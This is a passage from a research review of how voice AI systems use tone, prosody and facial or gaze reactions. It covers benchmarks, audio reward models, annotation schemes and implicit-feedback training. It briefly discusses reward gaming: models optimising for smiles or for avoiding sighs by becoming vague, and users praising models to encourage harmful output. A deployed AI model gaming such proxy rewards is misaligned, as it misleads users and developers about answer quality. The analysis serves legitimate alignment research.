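*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* reports the broadest test of recent voice systems, run in September 2026 on 28 systems from 11 companies. Nine were commercial products for live conversation. Each of the 183 scenarios keeps the caller's words fixed and changes the sound, and the system has to choose an action from a menu. In one, a customer in debt says, "I can do forty dollars today." The right action is to take the payment if he sounds calm and to start a hardship review if he is sobbing. In others, a caller who sounds like a child places a bet, or a medical monitor beeps behind a customer who agrees to have the power cut off.

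A system can get many of these calls right just by being good at reading. The test therefore compares each system with itself on the transcript, and then with a cascade:

advantage = (system on audio − system on transcript) − (cascade on audio − cascade on transcript)

Each term is an average score, with 1 point for the right action. The first bracket removes whatever the system could do by reading. The second removes changes caused by transcription, for example when noise hides the name of a drug. Of the 23 systems that could also run on transcripts, 11 had an advantage clearly above zero, including only one of the seven live products in the group of 23.

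When the sound indicated that the caller needed protection, the 28 systems carried out the routine request 41% of the time. They made the opposite error on 12% of calls, taking a protective step when nothing in the sound indicated a need for it. The cascade's rates were 58% and 15%, so hearing the call helped, but the systems still relied heavily on the words.

The four leading systems identified the cues about as often as human volunteers did, and their main remaining problem was deciding what to do about them. According to the paper's estimate, perfect hearing would have raised their average score by 0.04 points, and perfect decisions by 0.28. All four identified the beeping medical monitor, but three scheduled the disconnection anyway, and none placed the account on the protective hold that utility rules require.

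Many of these errors may occur because the system hasn't been told how the sound should change its response. When a scenario stated the relevant rule, 18 of the 23 systems had a clear advantage over the cascade, but only one did when the rule was implicit. This problem differs from DeSTA2.5-Audio answering "statement" to every question, because here the system has identified the cue and would act on it if told to. It is also more forgivable, since an agent that refuses a payment because the caller sounds sad, with no rule to support it, could easily seem patronising.

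The kind of emotion also mattered. When the leading systems recognised acute alarm, such as panic or gasping, they still followed the words in only 6% of cases. They did so in 52% of cases for quieter states, such as confusion, resignation and sarcasm, which are closer to what a user is likely to express about an assistant's reply.

The recordings are again mostly synthetic. Of the 309 that count towards the scores, 247 entered the test before any person had rated them. A Gemini model had approved them, but in a check on 61 recordings it agreed with people only a third of the time. Listeners later chose the intended cue in 78% of judgments, so most of the cues are probably audible. There were only about 20 volunteers, and they knew that the right action depended on the voice, so their results are a rough guide to how people would do. The comparison with the cascade was the only analysis planned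 in advance, and the estimates about hearing, deciding and stated rules came from exploring the results afterwards.

### Training models to use the sound

Models seem to make more use of a speaker's tone when they have also learned to generate speech. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2-Audio with Qwen2.5-Omni, which has nearly the same design but also learned to generate speech, on recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including whispering, laughing and sad. In both models, probes identified the style more than 80% of the time in the encoder and about 80% after the projector. When the models were asked to describe the tone, Qwen2-Audio's descriptions matched the style 19.7% of the time and Qwen2.5-Omni's 53.7%, compared with 14.3% for guessing. For whispers, the rates were 1% and 94%.

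Qwen2.5-Omni used the speaking style more than Qwen2-Audio did, even though its last layer held slightly less information about it. A probe's accuracy had fallen to about 74% by that layer, compared with nearly 80% in Qwen2-Audio. Learning to speak is a plausible reason, because a model that has to produce a tone of voice can use information about tone, but the two models' training data may also differ. Qwen2.5-Omni still recognised only 30% of the sad recordings and 4% of the confused ones, so it mostly improved on styles that are hard to miss. The gap between the probe's accuracy and the models' answers is also partly due to the test, because the probe learned the seven labels from examples, while the models had to describe a style like "enunciated" without being given the options.

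Most of the models that researchers can inspect internally are small and well behind the best commercial ones. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026) compared 19 open models with Gemini 3.1 Pro on tasks from six existing benchmarks. They measured how much the original voice contributed by replacing each recording with a synthetic reading of its transcript. On questions about stress, intonation and other patterns within a recording, the open models averaged 33.5% correct, with only 3 points coming from the original voice. Gemini scored 75.4%, with 26 points from the voice. The low recovery rates for question intonation in four small open models are therefore a poor guide to the best systems. Yet Gemini labelled only 1.1% of the mildly frustrated voices as frustrated, so a model that does well on benchmark questions about sound may still miss a faint cue in an ordinary request.

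Peng and colleagues then gave two of the open models further training. In both, probes could read many cues in the early layers but could no longer read some of them in later layers. They added a small set of adjustable weights to the layers where cues were lost and trained these weights on about 104,000 questions about 219 hours of audio. Accuracy on stress and intonation rose from 34.0% to 78.4% in Qwen2.5-Omni, slightly above Gemini, and from 35.4% to 66.2% in Gemma-4 12B. On questions about emotion, the speaker and the setting, the gains were 13 and 19 points.

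A model can get worse at understanding words as it makes such gains. To prevent this, Peng and colleagues penalized the model when its answers to questions about content drifted from its original ones, much as RLHF penalizes drift from the original model. Accuracy on those questions stayed within a point of its starting level with the penalty, but fell by 10.5 points in Gemma and 5.6 in Qwen without it.

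The two models' answers improved by about 27 points on the tasks the researchers probed, while the accuracy of probes on the last layer rose by only 7 points in one model and 11 in the other. This fits the view that the models had been underusing information they already held. The training shared no recordings with the benchmarks but covered the same types of question, which could have inflated the results. To test this, the researchers switched on the new weights only while the model processed the sound, not the question. Gemma kept more than half of its improvement, so it had learned more than the question format. Qwen kept only a third of its improvement on stress and intonation.

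Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, also found that training selected layers worked better than training all of them, when combined with an extra component that learns to classify the cues. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) describes a language model that receives a separate vector summarising the prosody. After training on roughly 1,000 hours of audio, it did better on tasks involving tone and emotion than the systems its developers compared it with. With the same vector but no training on those tasks, it did much worse, so the vector alone was not enough.

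Peng and colleagues trained their models to answer questions about a recording, such as which word the speaker stressed. But a model could learn to name the stressed word without learning to respond to it. A user who asks "Why did Clara *fire* Tom?" wants an answer that fits the stress.

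## Can audio reward models or annotated transcripts recover the loss?

A voice system can learn to answer "Why did Clara *fire* Tom?" and "Why did Clara fire *Tom*?" differently only if its training rewards different replies to the same words. Training can't do that if developers turn the speech into text before anyone judges the reply. But text can still teach a voice system other things, including when to speak.

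### Preference pairs from transcribed conversations

In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) let members of the public talk freely with Moshi, a voice model from the laboratory Kyutai that can listen while it speaks. Software transcribed the users' speech and recorded the time of each word, and the researchers then discarded the users' recordings for privacy. The language model Mistral Large 2 used the transcripts to score Moshi's replies on criteria such as accuracy, safety and whether Moshi had interrupted. It also wrote better versions of bad replies, and each bad reply and its correction became a preference pair. A synthesiser then read the users' words aloud at their original times to provide Moshi's audio input for training.

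This method keeps pauses and interruptions. Of 154,301 preference pairs, 57% corrected only the timing, 20% only the content and 23% both. In the preferred versions, Moshi waited where it had cut a user off and answered where it had stayed silent. The researchers trained Moshi with DPO on 93,490 pairs. Its average accuracy on three sets of spoken questions rose from 36.1% to 39.2%, and its average score on two safety tests rose from 70.9% to 77.8%.

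Much of the gain seems to come from teaching Moshi to answer rather than stay silent. Training on pairs that differed only in wording raised accuracy on questions by 0.6 points and lowered the safety score by 3.2. Training on pairs in which Moshi answered instead of staying silent raised accuracy by 3.3 points and the safety score by 6.3. The comparison isn't quite fair, because there were more than twice as many pairs of the second kind.

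Mistral Large 2 had no access to the users' tone, and neither did Moshi during training. If a user said "Perfect" sarcastically after a bad answer, Mistral Large 2 received only the word, and the synthesiser then gave it a new intonation. A long pause before the word would survive, but the flat pitch would not. The human evaluation would have missed this too, since the raters worked from transcribed conversations. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation may under-represent prosody and suggest using real recordings to measure what the synthetic voices lose.

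### Several rewards at once

Arora and colleagues built separate preference sets for words, audio quality, intelligibility and emotion, which cover more of how a reply sounds. Training on any one set improved the aspect it targeted, but training on all four together had a drawback.

| Quality | Before | One reward | All four rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words (score out of 10, higher is better) | 6.18 | 6.33 | 6.33 |
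| Naturalness of the voice (predicted rating, higher is better) | 2.16 | 3.06 | 2.85 |
| Words that a speech recogniser got wrong | 6.1% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Match with a human speaker's emotion (average rank among five systems, lower is better) | 2.29 | 1.98 | 3.00 |

Training with all four rewards left the emotional match worse than it was before any preference training. Arora and colleagues suspect that the reward for words encouraged safe, generic replies, which leave less room for expression. The training mix also contained more than twice as many pairs about words as about emotion. In their main results, they score each single-reward system mostly on its own target, so these results don't show whether training for clear speech alone would make a voice colder.

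None of the four rewards directly measures whether a reply suits the user's tone.

### Reward models that take sound

The next three projects each fine-tuned the open audio language model Qwen2.5-Omni to score spoken replies, but they used different criteria.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDiaReward*, used about 11,000 pairs of spoken dialogues, some 200 hours in all. The labels come from how the researchers made the pairs. In about four fifths of them, the preferred version is a recording of real people and the other is a synthetic copy with the same words. In the rest, both versions are synthetic, and the preferred one has fillers and sentence fragments that make it sound less like written English. Training minimises

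−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + λ(r⁺ + r⁻)²

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected versions, and σ is the function that turns a score gap into a probability. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty. It depends only on the gap, so both scores can drift upwards together, and the second term pulls them back towards zero. Without it, the average score of the preferred versions drifted to about 5.

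On new pairs, the larger version of the model picked the real recording over the synthetic copy 96.6% of the time, compared with 72.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini did slightly better on conversational wording, at 98.8% against 97.2%. But when three people judged each of 20 randomly chosen pairs, they agreed with the labels only 76.7% of the time. The sample is small, but a reward model that matches the labels better than people do may have learned to tell human recordings from synthetic ones more than to predict what people prefer.

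Lu and colleagues argue against this explanation. Their model also preferred the real recording 91% to 98% of the time when the copies came from three synthesisers it had not trained on, including one that defeated a dedicated detector of synthetic speech. This rules out reliance on the quirks of a single synthesiser, but not on something all synthetic speech has in common. In any case, the pairs don't test understanding of the user's intent. If someone in a recording had missed another speaker's sarcasm and answered cheerfully, that answer would still be labelled as better than its synthetic copy.

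Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *ParaS2S*, made the labels depend on the user's tone. ChatGPT wrote sentences that call for different replies depending on how the user says them, and a synthesiser read each one in two ways. For example, "I just bumped into my ex" can sound surprised or sad. Software transcribes each reply and describes its tone in words. ChatGPT then rates the reply from 1 to 5 using this text, the user's words and a written label for the user's tone.

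This judge was too slow for reinforcement learning, so the researchers had it score 320,000 replies and trained a reward model to predict the scores from the sound of the request and the reply. The voice system Kimi-Audio then answered each new request several times, and training made an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

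If every answer to a sad remark is equally cheerful, they all get the same score and the system has nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore first trained Kimi-Audio on example replies.

The average score for replies to sarcastic and sincere versions of a sentence rose from 2.67 to 4.29 with the examples and to 4.54 with reinforcement learning. A cascade scored 3.01. Systems that ignore tone typically score near 3, because the same reply often gets a 5 for one version and a 1 for the other.

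These scores come from the judge that the reward model imitates, so they could partly reflect the judge's quirks. The judge's ratings correlated with those of human experts at above 0.7, though it rated GPT-4o's replies to emotional requests about a point higher than the experts did. Human raters also scored the system higher after reinforcement learning. So *ParaS2S* does train for the user's intent, but that intent is a label ChatGPT assigned before a synthesiser read the sentence, and no real speaker confirmed it.

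*Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that scores both what a system says and when it says it. The model writes one analysis of the content and another of the timing, then gives a 1 if both are acceptable and a 0 if not. Most of the labels come from 6,361 synthetic dialogues, some with deliberate errors, such as a system that starts talking when the user has only paused for breath. People labelled another 389 real dialogues. The model first learned to detect events such as interruptions, then to imitate analyses written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for the right format and the right score.

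It was right on 98.5% of new synthetic dialogues and 77.3% of real conversations between people and voice assistants. GPT-4o was right on 68.2% of those real conversations, but there were only 44, so the difference is three or four conversations. On 53 conversations between people, GPT-4o did better, with 92.5% against 86.8%. When the model was trained without real examples, its accuracy on the conversations with assistants fell to 56.8%.

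Timing conveys some intent. A user who says "uh-huh" while the assistant is talking usually wants it to continue, and one who keeps talking over it wants it to stop. But if a user says "Perfect" sarcastically and the assistant responds to the literal meaning, a prompt, relevant answer could still get a score of 1. Chen and colleagues have not yet used their model to train a voice system.

Other projects base the reward partly on how well the reply fits the user's tone. For *GSRM* (2026), human raters judged whether the emotion of a reply was appropriate "given the user's content and tone". The reward model in *EchoChat* (2026) takes the user's audio and an inferred emotion, then scores the reply's content from 0 to 5 and labels its voice as matching or not. If the inferred emotion is wrong, the reward may favour the wrong voice.

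### Do the judges follow the words?

An audio reward model may inherit text dominance from the model it is built on. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, tested 11 audio models as judges. Each item has one sentence, recorded in two tones, and two replies, one suited to each tone. The judge gets one recording and must choose the reply that suits its tone, so a judge that ignores tone will be right half the time.

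With no hint about tone, the judges were right 48% to 55% of the time. When prompted to focus on emotion and prosody, the best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 65%. It reached 91% when given both recordings and both replies to match. Gemini could therefore tell the tones apart, but it often failed to use the difference when judging one recording at a time, as a reward model normally does.

Qwen2.5-Omni scored 50% without the hint and 47% with it. *SDiaReward*, *ParaS2S*, *EchoChat* and the dual-axis model all build on Qwen2.5-Omni, so any sensitivity they have to the user's tone probably comes from further training. *ParaS2S* provides such training by presenting the same words in different tones, but *SDiaReward* does not. Miller and colleagues tested only the original model, not these reward models.

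The task was hard for people too. Seven students who judged these single sentences were right 54% to 72% of the time, so some of the tones must have been unclear. In conversations where the right reply depended on when the user had become frustrated, people were right about 90% of the time. No model exceeded 55% when judging one conversation at a time, and faint cues can't explain that gap.

A judge that does respond to sound may respond to the wrong features. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, gave AI judges pairs of clips and asked which had better speech quality. The judges preferred a happy reading to a neutral one 53% of the time, compared with 41% for human listeners. They also preferred the louder of two otherwise identical clips 58% of the time. Human listeners shared that preference, so collecting human ratings wouldn't remove it. The judges' written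 explanations rarely named the feature that had changed the verdict, which makes such errors hard to find.

*LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests audio models as judges of safety, also finds that prosody can change their verdicts, but the direction of the change varies by model. Before training on a judge's scores, a developer should therefore check that the scores change when tone should matter but not when only the volume changes.

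### Writing the tone down

A developer can also keep the transcript and add the missing information as notes. Linguists have long had ways to do this.

Gail Jefferson, one of the founders of conversation analysis, devised symbols that a transcriber can type. Colons show a stretched sound, underlining shows stress, arrows mark sharp changes in pitch, and a number in brackets gives the length of a pause in seconds. A question mark means a rise in pitch, whether or not the speaker is asking anything. A reproachful "You're leaving already" might become "(0.8) You're leaving ↓alrea::dy." The notation describes the sound, so the reader still has to work out the intent. Transcribing an hour of talk this way can take a trained transcriber twenty hours or more.

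ToBI, short for Tones and Break Indices, is a stricter system for intonation. Labellers mark high (H) and low (L) tones on stressed words and at the ends of phrases, and grade the break after each word from 0 to 4. An English statement typically ends in L-L% and a yes/no question in H-H%, so ToBI can distinguish "You're leaving already" as a statement from the same words as a question. It has no label for a reproach, and it doesn't record loudness or voice quality.

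In a 1994 test by John Pitrelli and colleagues, pairs of labellers agreed about 80% of the time on whether a word had a pitch accent, but only about two thirds of the time on which kind. Ann Syrdal and colleagues estimated in 2001 that even experienced labellers take 100 to 200 times the length of a recording to label it. A five-second request would take 8 to 17 minutes, and the 200 hours of speech in *SDiaReward* would take at least 20,000 hours.

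Researchers annotate signing with software such as ELAN, which places rows of labels, called tiers, under the video. One tier can contain the gloss GIRL FALL, and another can show that the brows stay raised throughout. A translator with both tiers would have good reason to write "Did the girl fall?" Glossing the hands alone is slow, and adding tiers for the brows, head and mouth takes longer still. Because surprise also raises the brows, the annotator may need to record the function of the movement as well as the movement itself.

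Recent tests of language models have used much simpler notes, and these can help a great deal. *ParaS2S* includes a system in which ChatGPT writes the reply from a transcript and a correct label for the user's tone. This system scored 4.79 on sarcasm, compared with 3.01 for the cascade, which had only the transcript. The judge used the same labels, which favours the system with labels. Still, the result fits the experiments by Peng and Nuchged, in which a short written note often changed an answer that the recording had not changed.

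Software can also write the notes. *Hear2Act* (2026) tests whether assistants adjust their actions to reactions that users express through prosody. The assistants succeeded in 14.3% of cases with a transcript and 15.1% with the audio added. When a separate step first inferred the user's state from the audio, they succeeded in 39.6%. The extra step helps by putting the information in a form the assistants use better, since by the data processing inequality it can't add information that the audio lacked.

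Notes can help AI judges too. In *Hearing Between the Lines*, Chandra, Miller and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare spoken replies using transcripts, audio, or transcripts with software-generated notes on pitch, energy, apparent emotion and sound quality. On one set of replies, its judgments of tone and delivery matched human labels 35.4% of the time from transcripts, 37.7% from audio and 48.1% from transcripts with notes. Guessing would give 25%, and a second round of human ratings matched the first 75% of the time. The notes therefore closed about a third of the gap between transcript-only judgments and human agreement. However, they described the replies, not the tone of the user's request.

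The same researchers found that in about 55% of the pairs in that preference set, both replies were delivered unacceptably, yet the original raters had to pick a winner. Chandra and colleagues let raters answer "both good" or "both bad" instead. This matters for sarcasm because two cheerful replies to a sarcastic user can both be wrong, and a forced choice would still record one as preferred.

A mistaken tag may do more harm than no tag, since audio language models tend to accept a written description of a voice even when it is false. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) describes tests that check whether judges copy such notes or follow a supplied label instead of using the sound. The notes themselves don't seem to impair a model's understanding of the text. *ProsodyLM* (2025) describes a model trained with a prosody section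 beside each transcript. It was not significantly worse than text-only models at interpreting simple commands such as "Turn off the lights."

### Asking the speaker

Every remedy so far starts from a recording, and some recordings don't show what the speaker meant. For example, strangers may not hear a speaker's dry humour. On Grice's account, what someone means depends on what they intend, so the speaker is usually the best person to ask.

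An assistant can ask users what they mean during the conversation. If a user replies "No, move it back", the intent is now in the transcript, and a text-only reward model can use it. But users who were already clear will get needless questions.

Developers can much more easily ask speakers what they meant when they are paying them to produce preference data. After each session, the speaker could add a short note, such as "I was being sarcastic" or "this was a question", beside any line of the transcript that a reader might misunderstand. This takes seconds, compared with minutes for ToBI labels, and the developer can then delete the recording. A deaf signer could confirm that GIRL FALL was a question, although the instructions and answers should be in sign language if the signer prefers it.

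Speakers can also rate the replies themselves. Wu and colleagues suggest this, although their own raters reviewed the conversations afterwards. Speakers' ratings would reflect their tone, but the transcript would still lack it, and one rating per request is unreliable. A sensible combination would have the speaker write down what they meant and several annotators use that note to judge the replies. This would also reduce the risk that speakers reward flattery.

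Speakers don't always describe their own speech accurately. They may deny having been sarcastic. They may also reinterpret a vague request after seeing a good answer to it, so the notes should be made before they read the candidate replies. Speakers may be unaware of a tremor or a tired voice, so the notes are better evidence of what they meant than of how they felt.

### One request under each remedy

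Suppose the user in the meeting example says "Perfect, just what I needed" sarcastically and would prefer the apology (reply B) to the offer to send invitations (reply A).

| Remedy | What the reward depends on | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from transcripts, as in Wu and colleagues | The words and their timing | A wins, unless earlier complaints reveal the sarcasm |
| *SDiaReward* | How natural the dialogue sounds | Either can win, depending on how human it sounds |
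| Dual-axis model | Relevance and timing | A can pass if it comes at the right moment |
| *ParaS2S* | The words and the user's tone | B can win if the reward model detects the sarcasm |
| Jefferson or ToBI notes | The words, pitch and stress | B can win if annotators and the reward model interpret the notes correctly |
| Automatic tag | The words and a guess at the tone | Depends on the tag's accuracy |
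| The speaker's own note | The words and the stated intent | B wins |

The tag has to be more accurate than one might expect. Suppose, as before, that 20% of users who say this are sarcastic, and that software tags both kinds of remark correctly 77% of the time. That is about as informative as the audio classifiers were in the sarcasm test by Yadavalli and colleagues. Among remarks tagged as sarcastic, the share that really are sarcastic is

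(0.2 × 0.77) / (0.2 × 0.77 + 0.8 × 0.23) = 46%

More than half of the users tagged "sarcastic" are sincere, because there are so many more sincere users to mislabel. If annotators prefer A to B for 90% of sincere remarks and 10% of sarcastic ones, A still narrowly beats B after a "sarcastic" tag. The tag would have to be right more than 80% of the time to change that choice.

A less accurate tag can still help the assistant decide when to ask "Shall I keep the new time?" With the preferences assumed earlier, annotators who knew the user's tone would choose this question over A about 65% of the time after a "sarcastic" tag and about 44% after a "sincere" one. If the assistant asked only after a "sarcastic" tag, 77% of sarcastic users could correct the assistant, and 23% of sincere users would get a question they didn't need.

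## Can a user's tone and face serve as feedback, and should they?

A speaker who adds the note "I was being sarcastic" explains the request but doesn't say what they thought of the reply. Ratings are supposed to supply that, but *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Many more people sigh, laugh or frown, which takes no effort. If those reactions depended mainly on how good the answer was, a microphone or camera could give developers feedback from users who never rate anything.

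### Does the voice show whether a user is satisfied?

In *It's not only what is said, but how*, Ravi, Meyer and colleagues (2026) ran three laboratory experiments with about 100 people each. Participants used different kinds of voice assistant for different tasks, and the researchers measured the emotion in participants' tone and in their words. These emotions helped explain why satisfaction varied between devices and tasks. Luo and colleagues cite the work as evidence that tone predicts satisfaction beyond what the words alone predict. A researcher could measure tone's extra contribution with the subtraction that Yadavalli and colleagues used for sarcasm.

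In *Beyond Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one assistant to please people and two to annoy them. The good one answered promptly in a clear, warm voice and repaired its mistakes. The worst waited nine seconds to reply, sounded irritated and kept breaking up. The third took 4.5 seconds to reply and had a flat manner and background noise. After talking to each assistant, the 49 participants filled in a questionnaire, which the researchers used to class the experience as good, neutral or bad. A classifier then predicted the class from measurements of the participant's speech and was right 76% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

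People who had a bad experience spoke more quietly, with a rougher voice and less steady pitch. This fits Luo and colleagues' view that frustration with machines is quieter than the anger actors perform. A detector trained on actors may therefore rely on the wrong vocal cues.

The experience depended so heavily on the assistant that always guessing "good" for the best one, "bad" for the worst and "neutral" for the other would have been right for 124 of the 147 conversations, or 84%, compared with the classifier's 76%. The classifier could have done well by detecting the effects of long waits and repeated commands, without detecting displeasure. Ma and colleagues also looked for correlations between single features of the voice and satisfaction ratings. The strongest was about 0.25, and none remained significant after a correction for the number of features tested.

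To serve as preference data, tone of voice would need to distinguish pleased from displeased users of the *same* assistant. The two replies in a comparison often come from similar models and differ much less than an immediate answer and nine seconds of silence do.

### What the words already reveal

Text can reveal frustration that a list of angry words would miss. In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024) studied 555 conversations from a working system that books appointments and directs people to the right department. Three experts labelled each conversation as frustrated or not, with only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.48). The researchers then compared several ways of detecting frustration automatically.

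| Method | Frustrated conversations it caught | Share of its alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords, such as insults and swearing | 1% | 100% |
| Sentiment model, last message only | 58% | 51% |
| Classifier using features of the dialogue | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation | 96% | 74% |

Luo and colleagues cite the keyword result to support their claim that much frustration is not expressed in words, but GPT-4o detected nearly all of it from text. The evidence was spread over several turns rather than concentrated in a rude word. In one conversation, a user who works until six asks for a later appointment, and the system offers the next free slot anyway. Users also repeat requests that the system has ignored. Every method in the comparison used text, so the results can't show how much frustration was audible only in the voice.

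The labels also came from observers, who can only label the frustration they notice. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used users' own reports instead. Of its 824 typed messages to ChatGPT, 17.8% followed a reply that the user had marked as dissatisfying. Each detector's score was the share of its alarms that were right, averaged over settings from strict to lenient. Guessing would score 17.8%. The best detectors scored about 33%, and GPT-5.1 scored about 26% from the message alone.

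The two tests also differ in other ways, since a whole conversation contains more evidence than one message. Still, the gap suggests that many dissatisfied people type their next request without complaining. Hearing a user's voice could help most in these cases, if the same people would have sounded annoyed when speaking.

Some of the detectors did much better when they could compare a message with the user's previous one, with one score rising from 20% to 33%. In an example from Saito and colleagues, a user asked for an Instagram biography for a watch shop, got one, and replied "SHORTER". The abrupt change of style is more informative than the word. Ma and colleagues similarly recommend comparing a person's voice with how that person sounded earlier, because a flat tone may be normal for one user and a bad sign in another.

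Even open praise is a poor training signal. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied comments such as "Great job!" and "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" in two large collections of chats. In one collection, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get the model to do something harmful, and the user was praising the model to encourage it. A developer who rewarded every praised reply would reward some replies to these harmful prompts.

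Liu and colleagues also had a stronger model rewrite each criticised reply to address the user's complaint, then trained on the rewritten versions. The detail in the complaints helped on a test of short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Unlike a complaint about a missing label, a sigh doesn't identify the fault, so a developer who relies on sighs has less to work with than Liu and colleagues had.

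### How machines have learned from faces

Facial feedback has worked in a few small experiments. In Jaques, McCleary and colleagues' *Learning via social awareness* (2018), a program called Sketch RNN drew cats, crabs and rhinoceroses as pen strokes, generating each drawing from a list of 128 numbers. A webcam recorded 28 people while they looked at 334 drawings, and software measured how strongly they smiled, frowned or concentrated, relative to their usual expression. One neural network learned to predict these reactions from the 128 numbers, and another learned to shift the numbers to improve the predicted reaction.

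In a blind comparison, 79 new people preferred the resulting drawings 2,843 times and the originals 1,770 times. The signal was noisy because people also smiled at the idea of an AI drawing or at their own face on the webcam, and one viewer beamed at a scribble. Viewers also looked sadder as the session went on. Much of the amusement at the situation averages out, since it affects good and bad drawings alike. The new cats tended to have larger, smiling faces. People may like such faces in a drawing of a cat, but they are also an obvious way to get a smile.

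In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) wanted reactions from people who weren't trying to teach. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi move around a grid. It earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, but lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

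Software then measured the movements of each viewer's face and head. A neural network learned to use a short stretch of these movements to estimate which of the three rewards the taxi had just received. The network got no information about the taxi or the grid, so that the same mapping from reaction to reward could work for other tasks.

In the next stage, the taxi no longer knew which kind of object was worth what. Three kinds of object and three rewards can match up in six ways, and the taxi started by treating all six as equally likely. After each event it updated its belief:

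P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) · P(m)

Here m is one of the six ways of matching objects to rewards, q is the object the taxi just reached and x is the viewer's reaction. Suppose the taxi reaches an unknown object, the viewer smiles, and the network gives a 50% chance that the reward was +6, 30% that it was −1 and 20% that it was −5. The chance that this kind of object is worth +6 rises from a third to a half. A second smile at the same kind of object, with the same network probabilities, raises it to about 66%. The taxi acts on the most probable matching and the viewer reacts again, so later reactions can correct an early mistake.

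Ten new viewers tried this live. With nine, the taxi earned more than it would have by moving at random, and with seven it ended up favouring a matching that leads to the best behaviour. The researchers also applied the mapping to videos of people watching a robot sort rubbish. Averaged over viewers, the reactions produced a ranking of eight of the robot's movements that had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct ranking. The six researchers had tried the job themselves, watching the viewers' faces with the objects on the grid disguised. They averaged 0.21 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the best scored 0.57.

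These conditions were about as favourable as they could be, because the viewers had money at stake, watched one thing and reacted to events that happened one at a time. Someone who asks an assistant for a recipe while looking for a pan may frown because they can't find the pan, rather than because of the assistant's answer.

People behave differently when they think a machine is learning from their faces. For *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues had 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam train a character in a Mario game by pressing keys for good and bad moves. They told some of the visitors that their expressions would also train it. Only the key presses actually did, because reading faces accurately in real time was too difficult in a museum. The visitors who had been told this exaggerated their expressions, and software could later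 predict their key presses from their faces more accurately than other visitors'. In a simulation, a character could learn from these predictions alone. On Grice's account, a smile exaggerated for the machine is closer to a deliberate signal than to a symptom.

### From faces to language models

Chang and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models, using gaze and mouse position instead of facial expressions. Their data came from 59 online workers who asked AI models about topics of their choice. In 695 comparisons, a worker read two answers side by side and chose one, while the website recorded the mouse position and used the webcam to estimate where the worker was looking, about ten times a second.

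Both answers were usually competent, and reward models that had only the text predicted the worker's choice about 55% of the time. A classifier that also used the mouse and gaze records was right 64% of the time. The researchers then trained eight language models with DPO on the classifier's predictions. Answer quality improved by 0.35 points, compared with 0.12 points when the predictions came from text alone.

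Mouse data was more useful than gaze data, partly because people have to scroll to read a long answer. The classifier relied more on gaze when answers were short. The 64% may be somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the comparisons, including those they later tested the classifier on. People may linger over an answer because they like it or because it confuses them, so reading time is ambiguous. Chang and colleagues expect future assistants to use facial expressions and hand gestures as well, and these would be ambiguous in more ways.

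### What is a frown evidence of?

The best-known objection to reading faces is that expressions don't correspond reliably to emotions. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research and concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would explain, but not consistently enough to infer the emotion from the face. People also scowl when they concentrate or have a stomach ache, and expressions of the same emotion differ between cultures and situations. Barrett has estimated that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry.

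This is a strong objection to software that labels a user "angry", but a weaker one to EMPATHIC, which never names an emotion. EMPATHIC only needs people to react differently to good and bad outcomes in a particular setting, and it can learn an unusual pattern. If one viewer always laughs when the taxi crashes, a mapping fitted to that viewer can treat the laugh as a sign of a bad outcome. Jaques and colleagues also checked what expressions meant in their own setting before using them. In a pilot with seven people, looking content had a correlation of 0.58 with a high rating, and appearing to concentrate had a correlation of about −0.58.

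The reply works only for people whose reactions are represented in the training data. Cui and colleagues warn that a shared mapping may work worse for some groups. A mapping learned from hearing people, for example, could misread the facial grammar of Deaf signers.

Even when a user's reaction is easy to read, it may be about the news in an answer rather than the answer itself. Kim, Levy and Liu (2020), in *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations*, tried to separate the two in conversations with Amazon's Alexa. Annotators listened to each utterance and rated how positive the speaker sounded in general and, separately, how pleased the speaker sounded with Alexa, both from −3 to +3. Someone talking sadly about a dead pet could score low on the first scale and neutral on the second. An annotator who has the conversation can try to make this distinction,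 but a classifier that receives only the moment when the user sighed has no basis for it.

The confusion does harm when it affects some replies more than others. It often will, unlike the amusement at an AI that draws, which affects every reply equally. Suppose 60% of travellers sigh when an assistant tells them that their flight is cancelled, however tactfully it does so, and only 10% sigh at "Your flight may be delayed". A reward for avoiding sighs would strongly favour the vague reply, even though the traveller who gets it loses the chance to rebook early.

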